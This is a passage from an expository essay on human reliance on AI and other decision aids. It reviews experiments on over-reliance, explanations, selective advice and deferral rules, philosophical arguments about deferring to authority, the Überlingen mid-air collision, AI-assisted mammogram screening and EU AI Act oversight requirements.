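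The third remedy rests on the hope that people who understand common biases will be less overconfident. Marvin Cohen had already worked on a related idea for fighter pilots. *Display Techniques for Pilot Interactions with Intelligent Avionics* (Cohen, Tolcott and McIntyre, 1987) proposed cockpit displays that would present information the way pilots think about it while protecting them from the errors this way of thinking can cause. Three Air Force pilots helped design the displays and then rated them. Their ratings show what the pilots liked, but not whether the displays improved decisions.

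Sieck and Arkes' experiment with the equation for predicting jurors' opinions is a better test. Students who had studied graphs of their own overconfidence agreed with the equation more often than the others. A rough estimate from the published averages is that the ordinary group went against the equation in about 23% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. In the group that had seen the graphs, these figures fell to about 14% and 9%. The estimate includes cases in which students never looked up the prediction, but neither group shows any sign of knowing when the equation was wrong. Seeing the graphs made students more accurate because they disagreed less often with a better predictor.

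Other designers change the order of work instead of the user's beliefs. Asking people for their own answer first gives them something to compare the advice with, and may stop the advice from shaping their first impression. In the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, asking first improved how often people accepted the advice, but not their ability to tell when to accept it. The benefit probably depends on whether users already accept too much advice or too little. Those who accept too much may gain from having an answer to defend, but those who defend their answers too stubbornly, as in most of Berger and colleagues' datasets, need to become more willing to accept advice.

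A stronger measure is "cognitive forcing", which makes advice harder to accept, for example by imposing a delay. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites 2021 work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such measures reduced over-reliance but required more effort. Reducing over-reliance helps only if users do not also reject much more of the correct advice. If an aid is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, accepting ten percentage points less of its wrong advice adds 2.5 correct answers per 100, but accepting 3.3 points less of its correct advice cancels that gain.

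*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* made all participants spend at least 20 seconds on every case, and they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Every group had this delay, so there is no way to tell whether it helped, but it clearly was not enough to make people good at catching errors.

Feedback has had mixed effects. Students in Jones and colleagues' study learned how far to trust an adviser in general, but did not visibly get better at spotting its false claims. Li and Steyvers' participants also received feedback, but they had confidence scores that differed from case to case. A plausible explanation is that feedback helps users tell good advice from bad only if they can see something that predicts the aid's errors. Otherwise they can learn little more than the aid's average accuracy.

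### Why explanations persuade

Explanations often make users more likely to accept an aid's advice, whether it is right or wrong, even though they can show how the aid works, expose a doubtful step and make users think again. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

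Users who cannot check an explanation may find one for a wrong answer just as convincing as one for the right answer. The same review cites experiments in which even explanations with no useful content raised trust. Details of a model can also distract people from the case they are judging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people how a model had reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors.

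*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested two forms of transparency, explaining the advice and breaking it down by data source. In the experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had assessed each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the combined assessment, which was right for 12 of the 16 cars each person judged. Some also saw the two separate assessments, a short written explanation, or both.

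| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination (*d′*) | Leaning (*c*) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 68% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 | 61.8% |
| Advice by data source | 72% | 64% | 0.2 | −0.5 | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 72% | 60% | 0.3 | −0.4 | 63.9% |
| Both | 77% | 65% | 0.4 | −0.6 | 66.9% |

The researchers call the share of correct decisions "appropriate reliance". It was five percentage points higher in the last group than in the first, but breaking down the advice added only 1.3 points by itself. Averaged across the conditions with and without explanations, breaking down the advice added 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Explanations added a statistically significant 2.9 points on average.

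Participants in the last group accepted about nine percentage points more of both the correct and the wrong advice than those in the first. This raised their accuracy because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, but they still scored eight points below the AI.

The researchers expected people to be more careful when the assessments of the photographs and the specifications disagreed. Instead, participants hardly reacted to disagreement and treated agreement as confirmation. When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 71% to 80%, and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its assessments agreed or not, so agreement was no reason for extra trust. Even without that arrangement, agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because both assessments came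 from the same model and could share a mistake.

This does not show that people would ignore a disagreement that really predicted errors. Nobody told the participants what disagreement meant, and they received no feedback that could have taught them. The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict implies about the advice's reliability. Both changes would make the breakdown more like the warnings Lehner and colleagues had in mind, but the experiment tested neither change.

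### When explanations make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps when it lets the user verify the answer. If the explanation is that a patient takes a certain drug, for example, a doctor can check this in the medication record. A list of the factors that most influenced a diagnosis doesn't help in this way, because the doctor still can't tell whether the model weighed them correctly.

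A check like this can be useful even if it catches few errors. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and five of its 20 wrong recommendations rest on a claim the doctor can see is false. The doctor rejects only those five and solves three of them, so 83 cases end up correct. The doctor keeps all the correct advice, and each check takes seconds, which leaves time to work on the rejected cases. The doctor still follows the other 15 wrong recommendations, because an explanation can state true facts and still draw the wrong conclusion or leave out something important.

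Checking a source can also falsely reassure users, as it did some of the physicians who used CORA. A citation makes the relevant text easier to find, but the user still has to know enough to see whether the text settles the question.

Contradictions are easier to notice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites one study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers. Designers can hardly add inconsistencies on purpose, but the finding is a reason not to remove them to make a system sound more polished.

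The Air Force specialists usually worked out their own targets, compared them with the system's and wanted to know why the two differed. Tolcott and colleagues therefore recommended letting users place their own choice beside the system's and compare the factors behind each, with more detail on request. This would direct attention to where the choices differ and where the user might have information the system lacks. It would probably improve discrimination more than a general account of the system's reasoning, though the 1989 experiment did not include a side-by-side display.

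### Information that does not recommend a decision

Sivaraman and colleagues studied what happens when an AI system offers other information alongside or instead of a recommendation. They observed six intensive-care teams and then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating sepsis often have to decide how much fluid to give, when to use drugs that raise blood pressure and when to remove excess fluid, and guidelines leave much of this to their judgment.

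Each doctor worked on one case without AI and three with different AI displays. The displays combined eight kinds of information drawn from the records of about 100 similar patients. They could show what was typical or unusual about the patient, the risk of a bad outcome, whether that risk differed between treatments, what other doctors had done, or which plan looked best.

Some of this information influenced doctors merely by mentioning an option. In one case, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered giving diuretics, and nine of those 12 gave them. Of the six doctors who worked without AI, one considered them. A mention can remind a doctor of a good option or draw attention to a bad one. Several participants also reconsidered a plan after seeing that few colleagues had chosen it for similar patients, although an unusual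 choice is not necessarily wrong.

Sivaraman and colleagues also found that doctors often became more confident when the AI agreed with them. As with the used cars, this added confidence is justified only to the extent that agreement predicts being right. When doctors disliked a recommendation, they sometimes dismissed it, but sometimes they worked out why they disagreed and reached a clearer diagnosis.

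The information about unusual features worked differently, because it prompted doctors to recheck the patient's record. For a patient given the name Deborah Walker, it included a history of heart-valve disease, which can make extra fluid dangerous, but her notes described a recent heart scan with no sign of the disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for further evidence, concluded that her heart could tolerate more fluid, and made the opposite decision to the one the AI would have suggested. None of the six doctors without AI gave more than a litre. The list of *typical* features had no noticeable influence on anyone.

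Doctors saw little use for AI in decisions that guidelines already settle, except as reassurance. They were more interested in help with discretionary choices, such as when to withdraw treatment from a patient who has been in intensive care for days. Several wanted to examine the patient's data before seeing the AI's findings, and one would have returned to an unusual heart rate only if the first treatment was not working. A display that followed these preferences would interrupt doctors when they had reason to doubt their own judgment, but not in routine cases.

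The study can't show whether any of this improved discrimination. Only five or six doctors saw each display for a given case, and the researchers analysed the doctors' reasoning but didn't score their decisions as right or wrong. Experts often disagree about the best treatment for patients like these, so nobody knows whether Deborah Walker would have been better off with the extra fluid.

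## Fixed rules in place of case-by-case choice

Users who still can't tell right advice from wrong after training and warnings can decide in advance to treat all of it the same way. Lehner and colleagues concluded that such users should either routinely accept an aid's advice or routinely ignore it, although they acknowledged that this seems to contradict the spirit of decision aiding. Three years earlier, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz had reached a similar conclusion about deferring to people in authority.

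### Raz's argument for full deference

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz imagines someone who can identify a range of cases in which an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do. This person first makes up their own mind. If the authority disagrees, they give its answer extra weight because of its better record, and sometimes change their mind. When they do, they make mistakes at the authority's rate, but when they still disagree, "the rate of my mistakes remains unchanged". Raz concludes that they can match the authority's error rate only by "allowing the authority's judgment to pre-empt mine altogether" (quoted in Lackey, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, 2018).

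Suppose the authority is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the person on 60%, with independent errors. Out of 100 questions they disagree on 46, and the authority is right on 28 of those. If the person gives way in a random half of the disagreements, they get 65 answers right, compared with 70 if they always give way and 60 if they never do. The number of right answers rises in a straight line with the share of disagreements in which the person gives way, as in the 1989 formula. Raz leaves out lost time, so his person never does worse than they would alone, unlike the user in the 1989 example.

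The argument assumes that the authority is more reliable in these cases and that the person knows it. Raz also assumes that "there is no other relevant information available", and most of the argument depends on this. Someone who adds weight to the authority's side will still dissent where their own opinion is strongest, and the strength of an opinion can indicate whether it is right. Suppose the person feels sure in 16 of the 46 disagreements and is right in ten of those 16, but is right in only eight of the other 30. By dissenting only when sure, they get 74 answers right and beat the authority. Raz's assumption and the first 1989 formula both rule this out.

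In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's argument from political authority to belief. She cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People predict green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time if the order is random. A user who accepts 70% of an aid's advice because the aid is right 70% of the time makes the same mistake.

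Zagzebski calls an authority's view a preemptive reason, meaning one that replaces a person's other reasons rather than being weighed with them. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry. McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, points out that Zagzebski's first cases concern trust in how another person forms beliefs, not in what that person tells others. This kind of trust fits a decision aid quite well, since the reason to defer to an aid is that its method is more reliable.

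### Advice that is plainly wrong

Lackey's main objection is that full deference leaves people no defence against absurd advice. Zagzebski considers a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that the patient may stop regarding the physician as an authority. But the patient can recognise the order as absurd only by comparing it with what they already know about pills, and Lackey argues that preemption forbids weighing reasons in this way. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) also argues that replacing all of one's own reasons with the authority's view causes problems.

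Lackey proposes policies that she thinks would do better than the rats, such as following an authority except when one knows it is wrong, except when one is certain it is wrong, or except when one finds its advice highly doubtful. The first can't fail, because someone who knows the advice is wrong loses nothing by rejecting it. But people can't reliably distinguish knowing from feeling that they know. The other two help only if the doubts are accurate enough, which on yes-or-no questions means that more than half of the rejected advice must be wrong. The students in Sieck and Arkes' experiment were usually wrong when they went against the equation, so an exception for doubtful advice would have served them badly.

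This difficulty doesn't affect another of her points, that a person can follow an authority every time without setting their own reasons aside, by giving its view enough weight to outweigh them. Raz's argument about accuracy therefore supports always accepting the advice, but it doesn't require anyone to stop thinking about it. This matters in practice because doctors who accept all of a program's advice but write down when they would have disagreed give their hospital a way to find out where the program fails.

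In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower form of deference, in which a layperson should set aside only reasons that belong to the expert's field and that the expert has presumably considered. The layperson may still use other evidence, such as how many other experts agree. An expert has usually already considered the layperson's evidence, so a layperson who adds it again will move away from the better judgment, perhaps by counting the same evidence twice. Advice can also seem absurd and still be right. For example, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were 12 metres longer, it could hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, which most people find hard to believe.

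Grundmann thinks laypeople seldom have relevant evidence that the expert lacks. Users of decision aids often have evidence that the aid lacks. For example, a doctor has met the patient, while the program has only a scan. On his view, the doctor could override the program because of a fact missing from its data, as in a broken-leg case, but not because the same scan looks different to the doctor. This exception is easier to use than Lackey's, since a doctor can name a missing fact and a colleague can check it.

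Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, weighing their testimony as evidence and judging them partly by how well they explain things. She argues that people can often tell which expert explains a subject better even if they can't tell which is more reliable. Judging language models by their explanations is risky, since the one in Jones and colleagues' study persuaded students to accept false answers about as often as true ones.

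### When two authorities disagree

Lackey also objects that full deference offers no answer when two authorities disagree. A Russian crew had to choose between conflicting authorities on the night of 1 July 2002, when their Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes, and both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The planes collided, and all 71 people on board died.

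The German accident investigators, the Bundesstelle für Flugunfalluntersuchung (BFU), reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders. The timeline follows BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The crew begins to descend, and TCAS says "climb" | TCAS says "descend" |
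| 34 | | The pilot begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb | |

A copilot in the Tupolev with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory.

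The controller and TCAS each gave advice that could have prevented the crash. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. MiGFlug's article *Überlingen* quotes the investigators as saying that the accident would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

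TCAS coordinates its advice between aircraft, so an order for one crew to climb usually comes with an order for the other to descend. If one crew rejects its order, it can become dangerous for the other to obey. The 1989 calculation doesn't cover this danger, because its user decides alone. Each crew needs to predict what the other will do, so even pilots who are good at spotting wrong advice would benefit from a fixed rule.

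In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS instructions even against a controller's orders. According to MiGFlug, the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS priority. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, notes that pilots who learned to use TCAS in the United States had always followed it over the controller.

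There were good reasons to give TCAS priority over the controller. The controller did not know which instructions either crew had received from TCAS, and he could not have seen on his radar that the Boeing was descending until 20 seconds before the collision. He was also working alone at two workstations and had turned his attention to another aircraft. A crew with half a minute left can't find out any of this, so somebody had to decide beforehand which instruction crews should follow.

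The rule still leaves pilots some discretion. In 2004 the BFU asked ICAO to make its procedures uniform and clear, so that pilots follow a TCAS instruction at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A pilot who is told to climb but can't do so safely may stay level, but must not descend. Pilots can thus refuse plainly dangerous advice, but they can't act on a general doubt about TCAS or make the manoeuvre that most disrupts coordination between the two aircraft.

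### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

Other fixed rules divide the cases between people and an aid. A common proposal is to let an AI decide when it is confident and give people the rest. If the AI keeps a share *w* of the cases, the change in accuracy compared with the AI deciding everything is

(1 − *w*) · (*u*₂ − *a*₂)

where *u*₂ and *a*₂ are the accuracy of the people and the AI on the cases handed over. As with flagged advice, the rule helps only if people do better than the AI on those cases, which may be even harder for people.

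Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions involved specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and spotting deception. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time.

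The AI was right on 37.7% of the 122 test questions in the group where it was least confident, while people alone were right on 28.4%. Handing all of these questions to people would have lowered accuracy on them by about nine percentage points. The researchers therefore used a separate set of questions to set confidence thresholds. Their best rule raised overall accuracy by 0.4 points to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

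People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect assignment would have reached 77.8% accuracy. But the AI's confidence was a poor way to identify those questions. On the three tests of deception, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The assignment rules used the AI's answer for at least 93% of the questions.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the low-confidence questions by showing them the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

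Xu and colleagues regard this as evidence of over-reliance, but it is fairly weak evidence because people did not get worse on questions the AI got wrong. It does show that the help mostly passed on the AI's correct answers and did little to help people correct its mistakes, which they were involved to do. Some participants used a suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions, and people tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

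Dividing a question into parts worked no more consistently. The AI split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and passed on the roughly one-fifth it was unsure about. People did better with this method on questions about long texts, but much worse on graduate-level science questions. It didn't help them spot deception. On that task, the AI divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and never asked whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

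The participants were laypeople, and specialists might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes. An organisation considering such a rule should test its own staff on the cases it plans to give them, since their average accuracy across all cases doesn't show how well they will do on the hardest ones.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

A designer can also leave every decision with the user but withhold some of the advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,096 online participants each estimated how likely 50 defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. After a participant gave an estimate, a computer model predicted whether a risk algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth, and the participant saw the algorithm's estimate only if the model predicted that it would be. The researchers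 had trained this model on 6,250 estimates by earlier participants.

Other groups saw the advice never, always or at random. A fifth group saw it only when it really was closer to the truth, which the researchers could arrange because they knew what each defendant had done. The quadratic score in the table is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better:

| When participants saw the advice | Quadratic score | Advice adopted exactly, when shown |
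|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the model predicted it would help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72% |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | – |

The model chose correctly in 74% of cases and showed the advice in 37%. People who saw advice less often took more notice of it, even when the researchers chose the cases at random. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. They suspect that people get used to constant advice, but their experiment can't show whether that causes the effect.

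People did better with selective advice than with constant advice, though their scores were not high. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so someone who gave every defendant a 30% risk would have scored about 0.78, the same as people with selective advice. Noti and Chen also report a linear score, on which people with selective advice scored 0.622 and the algorithm about 0.60. The linear score is a poor measure of forecasting, because someone who gave every defendant zero risk would have scored about 0.67.

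Selective advice also led to fewer false alarms but more missed violations. If any estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people given selective advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. They missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. On these figures, a court would prefer constant advice if it considered a missed violation more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

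Withholding advice moves the hard judgment of when to use it from the user to the designer, who can train a model on thousands of past decisions. The tie-break method of Berger and colleagues goes further by never showing anyone the AI's answer. Noti and Chen's approach could be useful where users have strengths that a model can learn to recognise. But it needs records of how users decide without advice, and those records go out of date as the users or the aid change.

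### Sorting mammograms

The largest tests of using AI to assign cases have been in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, half of the mammograms were read this way. AI scored each of the others from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. These radiologists could see the AI's findings.

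Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI and 5.0 in the group without it, and radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI. Detecting more cancers is not necessarily better, since some would never have caused harm. The final results, published in January 2026, therefore compared how many cancers appeared between screenings. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This showed that the new method was no worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

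PRAIM, a German study of about 463,000 women, used AI to mark scans that looked normal and to warn radiologists who had dismissed a scan the system had classified as highly suspicious. The warning appeared only after the radiologist's own reading, and most readings triggered none. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

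Neither study fully separated the work of radiologists and AI, because radiologists could see what the AI had found. In 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued for a clearer separation, in which one works before the other or each takes different cases. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues supports this. Radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own so poorly that the researchers concluded it was usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

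Sorting scans by AI score can improve screening even if radiologists are bad at spotting the AI's mistakes, because it directs their time to the scans most likely to show cancer. But if low-scoring scans don't get a second reading, some mistakes become harder to find because no second radiologist can disagree with the first. A hospital can still check for these mistakes by sending a random sample of low-scoring scans to two radiologists who have not seen the score.

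### Laws that require human oversight

Some laws limit how far an organisation can replace a person's choice with a fixed rule. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and stop it. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation.

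The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it doesn't require them to reconsider every recommendation. A hospital could probably tell doctors to follow a program unless they know a relevant fact that it lacks, as long as they can still reject its advice. A rule that left no way to depart from the advice would be much harder to reconcile with the law.

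One reason lawmakers have for this, besides everyday accuracy, is accountability. A patient or a rejected job applicant may want somebody who can explain the decision, change it and answer for it. But it is fair to hold someone accountable for a decision only if they had the time, information and authority to make it differently. Someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may not have these, and their main role may be to take the blame.

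Discretion also helps protect against changed conditions and faulty or manipulated systems. An aid's past accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform after a new disease appears, a sensor breaks or an attacker alters its data. The Allegheny child-protection staff rejected some of the scores that a technical fault had distorted, which they could not have done under a rule of always following the score.

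The value of letting users override an aid, as protection against faults, depends on how often the aid fails and whether anyone notices. Suppose an aid is normally right in 95% of cases, and users override it in a random 2% of cases, where they are right 60% of the time. These overrides lower accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. If the aid's accuracy drops to 20% during a fault and users take over completely, accuracy is 40 points higher than the aid's until the fault ends. Allowing overrides then raises overall accuracy if faults affect more than about 1.7% of cases. If users notice only half of the faults, this threshold doubles to about 3.4%.

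Überlingen shows how easily people can miss a fault. Work on the control centre's systems that night had disabled a visual warning on the controller's screen. The BFU found that this warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough to keep the aircraft apart. The controller did not know it was missing, and nothing on his screen showed this. The investigators recommended that such systems show clearly when they are not working. Otherwise, when a broken system gives no warning, people may assume that all is well.

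The loss of skills is another reason to preserve some independent judgment. Lackey warns that people who have relied entirely on an authority may have little evidence of their own if they later stop trusting it. Noti and Chen found something similar on a small scale. Their algorithm never rated a defendant's risk as zero, and people who always saw its advice almost never did either. People without advice gave a zero in 10.5% of cases, and those estimates were more accurate than the rest of their estimates. People who received selective advice continued to give zeros.

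But a right to override advice doesn't preserve skill if people never practise. The Noti and Chen result suggests that regular work without advice may do more for independent judgment than a right to override that nobody uses. Such work also lets an organisation measure unaided accuracy, which it needs to know to set any of these rules.

The main criticism of oversight laws is that they depend on people spotting wrong advice, which people often do badly. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight called for. He also warned that the policies can make a flawed algorithm seem safe by giving the impression that somebody will catch its mistakes.

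Article 14 mentions automation bias, which is part of this problem, but knowing about a bias doesn't show people which advice is wrong. Green proposed that agencies provide evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. A hospital could gather this evidence by mixing known errors into a program's advice during a supervised test and recording how much of the wrong advice, and how much of the correct advice, its doctors reject. It could also switch off part of the program and see how long the doctors take to notice.
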